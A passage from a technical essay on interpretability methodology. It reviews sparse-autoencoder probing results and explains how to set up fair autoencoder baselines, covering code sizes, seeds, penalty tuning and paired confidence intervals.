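Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a code made of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Their result is evidence against using current SAEs to improve probes, but weaker evidence about whether the SAEs' units match the model's features.

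### Concepts from the SAEs' own list

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on 500 concepts for each model layer. These concepts should have suited SAEs because they came from published descriptions of what SAE units respond to. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 texts for training and about 72 for testing, some with the concept and some without. The table gives the mean AUC over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

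| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE unit chosen with the training labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE unit chosen by its description | 0.695 |

The first method averages the activations for texts with the concept and for texts without it, and uses the difference between the two averages as its direction. It needs no SAE or gradient descent, but no other method in the benchmark did better.

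Most of the SAEs' shortfall came from the automatic descriptions. Using the linear probe's labels to choose a unit closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the probe. Wu and colleagues say that the descriptions often focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But the best unit barely beat word counts, so its score of 0.917 is little evidence that it captured anything beyond vocabulary.

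The SAE fell further behind the linear probe when the concept was rare, as most concepts are in ordinary text, although its sparsity might have helped there. When only about 1% of the examples were positive, the F1 score at layer 10 of the smaller model dropped from 0.91 to 0.68 for the linear probe and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE.

The order changed when the researchers added each method's direction to the activations to make the model write about the concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, the SAE scored 0.165 and the linear probe 0.098, both far below the 0.894 for asking the model to do so in a prompt. A direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily work well for changing the output.

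### SAEs on networks with random weights

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether people or language models can describe its units. If the descriptions are to tell us what a network learned, an SAE trained on an untrained network should produce fewer units that fit a description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this with the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (The paper's earlier title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.)

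They trained separate SAEs on the original models and on three random versions:

- All weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- The same, except that the model kept its trained word embeddings.
- The model's actual starting weights, from before any training.

A further control replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word got a different vector each time it appeared.

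A language model described each sampled unit, and a language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the unit. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The scoring method therefore detects some structure, but that structure doesn't have to come from training. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

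The sparsity of text may explain this. Any one passage contains only a few of the many possible words and topics, so the input may already be a sparse mixture, h = Dz, where z has few active entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wh = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same sparse z for an SAE to find. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear layers might also make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

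The entropy of the tokens that activated each unit did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. This entropy is low when a unit responds to only a few tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. Training seems to have produced units that respond to something broader than individual tokens, a difference the description scores did not capture.

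Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run randomised baselines and measure how abstract the units are, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The randomised baseline is the SAE counterpart of the untrained encoder in ordinary probing.

### Trained networks, random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they let training move the decoder only a limited distance from its random start. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, which largely determines in advance what activates each unit. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, where accuracy is for a probe that uses only the most informative unit and guessing would score 0.5.

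| SAE | Variance recovered, layer 12 | One-unit probe, layer 12 | One-unit probe, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.806 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.730 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.758 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.722 |

The paper's abstract describes the baselines as matching trained SAEs and cites probing scores of 0.69 for the baseline and 0.72 for the trained SAE. That comparison uses the random decoder at layer 12, which favors the baseline because a probe takes the code as input and the encoder that produces the code was still trained. The random encoder is the stricter control. Its lead over guessing was 62% of the trained SAE's at layer 12 and 73% at layer 19. Across all the models and layers tested with repeated runs, the trained SAE's advantage in one-unit probing was statistically significant in 21 of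 30 comparisons.

Still, random units did surprisingly well. The researchers point out that among tens of thousands of units, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. The units also take a trained network's activations as input, so some of their success comes from information the network had already made readable.

The researchers also tested fact editing by copying selected code units from one city's name to another's, so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The trained SAE scored 0.720, and the one whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.728. But that decoder's directions could have a cosine similarity to their starting directions as low as 0.8, which allows a component of 0.6 in a new, learned direction. An SAE with a fully random decoder scored only 0.554.

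Artificial data gave clearer evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its input well and still miss most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each recovered about 71% of the variance. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. The SAE's loss gives little weight to a feature that rarely appears, just as a pixel loss gives little weight to a small ball. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

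### Discovering unknown concepts

A probe needs labels, so it can test only for concepts a researcher has already thought of. *Position* (2025), a paper defending SAEs, accepts that they may be less effective for known concepts but argues that they are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. For example, an auditor could use an SAE to look for unexpected concepts that bias a model's output, or a medical researcher could use one to look for unknown predictors of a health outcome. On this view, the negative probing results don't count against the main use of SAEs. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, an SAE can also reveal several separate patterns in the same data, while a probe finds one direction per question.

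In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs as a tool for discovery by checking whether they could rediscover known categories. They trained SAEs with 16,384 units, without labels, on DINOv3's activations for small patches of photographs. For each of 150 labelled classes in another set of photographs, they found the unit that best indicated which patches belonged to that class.

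Mean average precision measures how well a unit ranks the right patches first, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.313 for a standard SAE, 0.093 for principal component analysis (PCA) and 0.031 for k-means, which sorts patches into clusters. PCA had the lowest reconstruction error of the three, so reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether the units matched concepts. In photographs of fish, SAE units also matched heads, eyes and dorsal fins, although training used no labels for body parts.

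The SAE had far more units to choose from than PCA, which raises the odds of a good match by chance. K-means had as many clusters as the SAE had units but did worst, so the number of units alone doesn't explain the result. An SAE with a random encoder would be a stricter baseline. Stevens and colleagues also used labels to pick the matching units, which a researcher looking for an unknown concept couldn't do.

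Paulo and Belrose found that a sparse autoencoder's units also vary between training runs, so when a unit seems to represent a new concept, researchers should treat that as a hypothesis. Once they have labelled examples of the concept, they can test the hypothesis with an ordinary probe and an autoencoder baseline.

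## How should the comparison be set up?

Setting up an autoencoder baseline requires several choices, and a mistake in any of them can create a gap between the two probe scores or hide one.

### Training inputs and architecture

The autoencoder's training inputs should match the studied network's in both content and preprocessing. If a researcher shrinks *Pong* frames for the autoencoder but not for the network, the ball may disappear from the autoencoder's inputs.

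Companies often release a trained network without its training data. A researcher can then train a smaller network with the same objective on available data, and train the autoencoder on that data too. The result will be about the objective, not the released network.

The encoders' architectures should match too, but normalisation layers need a separate decision if one baseline is an untrained encoder. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each unit using its average and variance over the training data, and an untrained network has not collected those statistics. Spiridonov and colleagues computed the statistics for their random layers from training patches. Kutluozen and colleagues left them at their starting values in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, because calibrating them on the evaluation images would have made the control depend on data. They excluded ResNet-50 from their overall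 counts. On the drawn scenes of people and animals, the R² for the positions was 0.95 for the untrained ResNet-50 and 0.93 for the trained one. Either decision is defensible, but readers need to know which one the researcher made.

The autoencoder's decoder has no counterpart in the studied network to match. Deepening Pixio's decoder raised its encoder's accuracy by about 20 points, so at least two decoder depths are worth trying. Training should continue until both the reconstruction loss and the probe's validation score level off, since autoencoders can learn fine details last.

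### A range of code sizes

If the comparison uses only one code size, the result can depend almost entirely on which size was chosen. Suppose the inputs vary along many independent directions and the concept is the direction with the 40th-largest variance. A linear autoencoder with 32 code units discards the concept, so a linear probe on its code gets an R² of 0, but with 64 units the code keeps the concept and the probe gets an R² of 1. A researcher who tried only 32 units would report that the network encodes the concept much better than the autoencoder, while one who tried only 64 would report that the network does no better.

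One autoencoder should have a code as long as the network's representation, and others should have codes several times shorter and longer. To claim that the network beats autoencoders in general, the researcher should show that its representation beats the best of these codes, chosen on validation data. A network that beats only the short codes may do so just because its representation has more dimensions.

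A VAE's penalty can switch off some of its code units. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) estimates that three to five of the ten units in a β-VAE with β = 4 were switched off on dSprites. Researchers who use a VAE should therefore report how many units are active, meaning units whose share of the penalty is clearly above zero.

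### Several seeds

A seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Two autoencoders that differ only in their seeds can learn different codes.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) provide the best-known evidence in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six kinds of VAE, six penalty strengths for each, 50 seeds and seven image datasets. They then scored each code on disentanglement, which is high when each code unit corresponds to one variable, such as an object's size or position.

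On average, the kind of VAE explained 37% of the variance in these scores, or 59% together with the penalty strength. The remaining 41% came from the seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, for instance, had no consistent relationship with disentanglement.

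These figures don't directly measure how much a probe's score would vary, because a linear probe can also decode a variable that is spread over several units. When Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the variables from the codes, more disentangled codes tended to give better predictions on dSprites and its variants, but the relationship was weak or absent on some other datasets.

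Later studies also found large differences between seeds. *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) trained 50 β-VAEs on climate data with different seeds. After matching each unit in a reference model to its counterpart in every other model, it found average correlations of only about 0.5. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained every model with ten seeds and reported results from the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. The paper lists this as a limitation because these results describe the best case rather than the expected one.

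Three seeds are often too few. On dSprites, Roy and colleagues report a disentanglement score of 0.305 for the β-VAE, with a standard deviation of 0.129 over three seeds, and 0.100 for an ordinary VAE. They calculate 95% intervals that don't overlap and call the difference statistically significant. But a 95% t interval for the β-VAE's mean runs from about −0.02 to 0.63, which includes the ordinary VAE's score. The half-width of a 95% t interval is about 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

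The baseline should be an average over at least five autoencoders trained from different seeds, reported with the spread. The studied network also has a seed, so a result from one trained copy applies only to that copy. Another run with the same objective might score differently.

### Does the decoder reproduce the target variable?

A low reconstruction loss doesn't show that the code retained the concept, since a small object contributes so little to the loss. The researcher should check the target variable itself:

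1. Run held-out inputs through the autoencoder and save the reconstructions.
2. Train a supervised network to predict the target variable from the reconstructions of the training inputs.
3. Compare its held-out score with that of the same kind of network on the original inputs.

If the two scores are close, the code must contain nearly all the information the supervised network can use, because the decoder had no other source for it. A gap between the linear probes then reflects how the code arranges the information. If the score on the reconstructions is much lower, the code may have lost the variable, and beating that autoencoder is weak evidence about readability. The decoder might also have failed to reproduce something the code contains, so a strong nonlinear probe on the code is a useful second check.

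Training the supervised network on reconstructions matters because they are often blurred. A network trained only on sharp frames might miss a blurred ball whose position is still clear.

When tested on text, the autoencoder has to generate each sentence from the code alone. Researchers often give the decoder the correct previous words during training, but doing so in the test would let information about the sentence bypass the code. To check whether the code preserves grammatical voice, researchers would let the decoder generate the sentences freely and count how many have the same voice as the originals.

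### The same probe, tuned separately

Tuning both probes by the same procedure will usually give them different settings, and forcing them to share one can distort the comparison. Ridge regression, a common linear probe, shows why. It minimises

loss = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

where α sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The penalty helps to prevent overfitting, but its effect depends on the scale of the activations. If we divide every activation by 5, the probe needs weights 5 times as large to make the same predictions, and the penalty on them is 25 times as large. The representation contains the same information as before, but the probe may score worse.

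Kutluozen and colleagues show how much this can matter. They probed trained and untrained versions of DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in their drawn scenes, first with α fixed at 1, then with α chosen separately for each representation by cross-validation, from a range of 0.001 to 100,000. Cross-validation here splits the training data into five parts and tests each value of α on one part after training on the rest.

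| Penalty | Untrained, R² | Trained, R² | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Cross-validated | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

Tuning removed more than half of the gap. The researchers explain that the untrained networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the same α restricted their probes much more. The trained network's score hardly changed, and it kept a smaller lead that was still clear for the small animals.

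Some of the paper's other forward scores have the same weakness. On photographs of celebrities' faces, for example, the trained DINOv3 had an R² of 0.39 and the untrained one had 0.07. Both scores were computed with α fixed at 1, so tuning α might narrow that gap too.

The same error can occur in an autoencoder comparison. A VAE's penalty pushes each code unit towards a variance of about 1, while the network's activations may vary far more or far less, so using the same α for both could favour either one. Rescaling every activation to the same variance helps, but α still needs tuning because some combinations of the rescaled activations may vary much less than others.

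The choice of layer can also favour the network. A researcher who reports the best test score from 24 layers gives the network 24 attempts and the autoencoder one. If all the layers were equally good and each score had an independent random error of one percentage point, the best score would be about two points too high.

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) used *nested cross-validation* to keep the test videos from influencing the probe. They tested whether models that answer questions about videos encode whether the evidence for an answer has appeared yet. For each held-out group of videos, they chose the layer and the penalty using only the remaining videos, then scored the chosen probe once on the held-out group. They also computed the averages and variances for rescaling from the training videos alone.

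Their study also shows how the choice of examples can distort a probe's score. When the clips without evidence all came from before the evidence appeared, elapsed time alone separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.950. Sampling those clips from both before and after the evidence reduced the AUC to 0.527. When elapsed time separates the classes as well as it did at first, a network and an autoencoder could both score near the maximum by encoding time, and their equal scores would not show whether the network encodes the concept.

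Repeating the comparison with a second family of probes is also worthwhile. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced their linear decoders with wide nonlinear ones, the difference between trained and random layers kept the same sign in 18 of 20 cases. Its size typically changed by about 0.01, and by at most 0.061, so they consider differences below about 0.01 too sensitive to the choice of decoder to interpret.

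### Intervals on the difference

The claim is about the difference between two scores, so that difference needs its own confidence interval. Separate intervals for the two scores can mislead because both probes are tested on the same examples and often do poorly on the same ones.

Suppose the network's probe gets 920 of 1,000 test examples right and the autoencoder's gets 900. On 40 examples only the network's probe is right, and on 20 only the autoencoder's is. The difference is 2 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.5, which includes zero. The paired calculation uses only the examples on which the probes disagree:

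SE = √((0.040 + 0.020 − 0.020²)/1000) ≈ 0.0077

This is about 0.8 points, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5.

For scores such as R², a *paired bootstrap* serves the same purpose. The researcher draws a random sample of the test examples with replacement, calculates both scores on it and subtracts one from the other. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the examples come in groups, such as frames from one video, the researcher should draw whole groups. Ben-Ami and colleagues resampled whole videos because neighbouring frames would otherwise count as independent evidence.

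Resampling the test examples captures only part of the uncertainty. In simulations by Braun, a test that resampled examples but kept the trained probe fixed gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a test that retrained the probe. The autoencoders also vary with their random seeds, so the bootstrap should resample the seeds too. Kutluozen and colleagues, who had five untrained networks, resampled both the scenes and the networks.

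A tie should also be reported with an interval. If the difference is 0.01 with an interval from −0.12 to 0.14, the experiment hasn't shown that the two representations are equally readable. Before running the experiment, the researcher should decide how small a difference would count as a tie, and then claim one only if the whole interval lies within that margin.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a *Pong* encoder's 256-number representation encodes the vertical distance between the ball and the player's paddle. The researcher trains five autoencoders at each of three code sizes and tunes every probe separately. The last column gives the R² of a supervised network that predicts the distance from the reconstructed frames.

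| Representation | Length | Linear probe, R² | From reconstruction, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 33,600 | 0.20 | n/a |
| Untrained encoder | 256 | 0.31 | n/a |
| Small autoencoder | 64 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Medium autoencoder | 256 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Large autoencoder | 1,024 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Studied network | 256 | 0.81 | n/a |
| Supervised bound | 256 | 0.97 | n/a |

A weighted sum of pixels can add a function of the ball's height to a function of the paddle's height, but it can't compute the distance between them. If the two heights were independent and equally likely to take any value, the best such sum would have an R² of 0.20, which is consistent with the pixel score.

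The network's largest lead, 0.77 over the small autoencoder, is the least informative. That autoencoder's reconstructions barely show the distance, so its code has probably lost information about the ball.

The lead of 0.35 over the medium autoencoder is better evidence. The two vectors have the same length, and a supervised network can predict the distance almost as well from the reconstructions as from the original frames. Suppose that resampling frames and seeds and retraining the probes gives an interval of 0.28 to 0.42 for this lead. The large autoencoder has four times as many code units and still scores 0.29 below the network. The untrained encoder scores 0.50 below the network, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

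The researcher can conclude that, at every code size tested, the network's training made the distance easier to read with a linear probe than reconstruction training did. If MLP probes scored 0.94 on the network and 0.91 on the medium autoencoder, the conclusion would hold mainly for linear probes.

Changing one score can change the conclusion. If the untrained encoder had scored 0.80, there would be little evidence that training helped. If the large autoencoder had scored 0.80, training for reconstruction with enough code units would have worked about as well as the network's own objective. If raw pixels had scored 0.80, the distance would have been readable from the input, so the network might only have preserved it.

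### Which claims each pattern permits

In the table, a win or a tie means one that the interval on the difference supports. More than one row can apply to the same experiment. None of the patterns is enough to claim that the network uses the variable or that the variable dominates the representation. The first claim requires an intervention, and the second requires a measure such as reverse predictivity.

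| Pattern | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The network beats every baseline, and the decoders reproduce the variable | Its training made the variable easier for this kind of probe to read than reconstruction did |
| The network beats the autoencoder, but the decoder doesn't reproduce the variable | The variable is readable from the network, but the autoencoder may have lost it |
| The network beats only the smaller codes | The lead depends on code size |
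| The network beats the autoencoder but ties with the untrained encoder | There is no evidence that training made the variable easier to read |
| The network and the autoencoder tie, and both beat the untrained encoder and the raw input | Training helped, and reconstruction was enough |
| The network, the autoencoder and the raw input tie at a high score | The variable was already readable in the input |
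| The autoencoder beats the network | The network's training left the variable harder to read than reconstruction did |
| The network wins with a linear probe but ties with an MLP | The network makes the variable easier to read linearly, but an MLP can read it equally well from both |
| Only the supervised bound is high | The input determines the variable, but this probe can't read it from any of the other representations |
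| Every score is low, including the supervised bound | The labels, the data or the supervised training may be at fault, so the comparison is uninformative |
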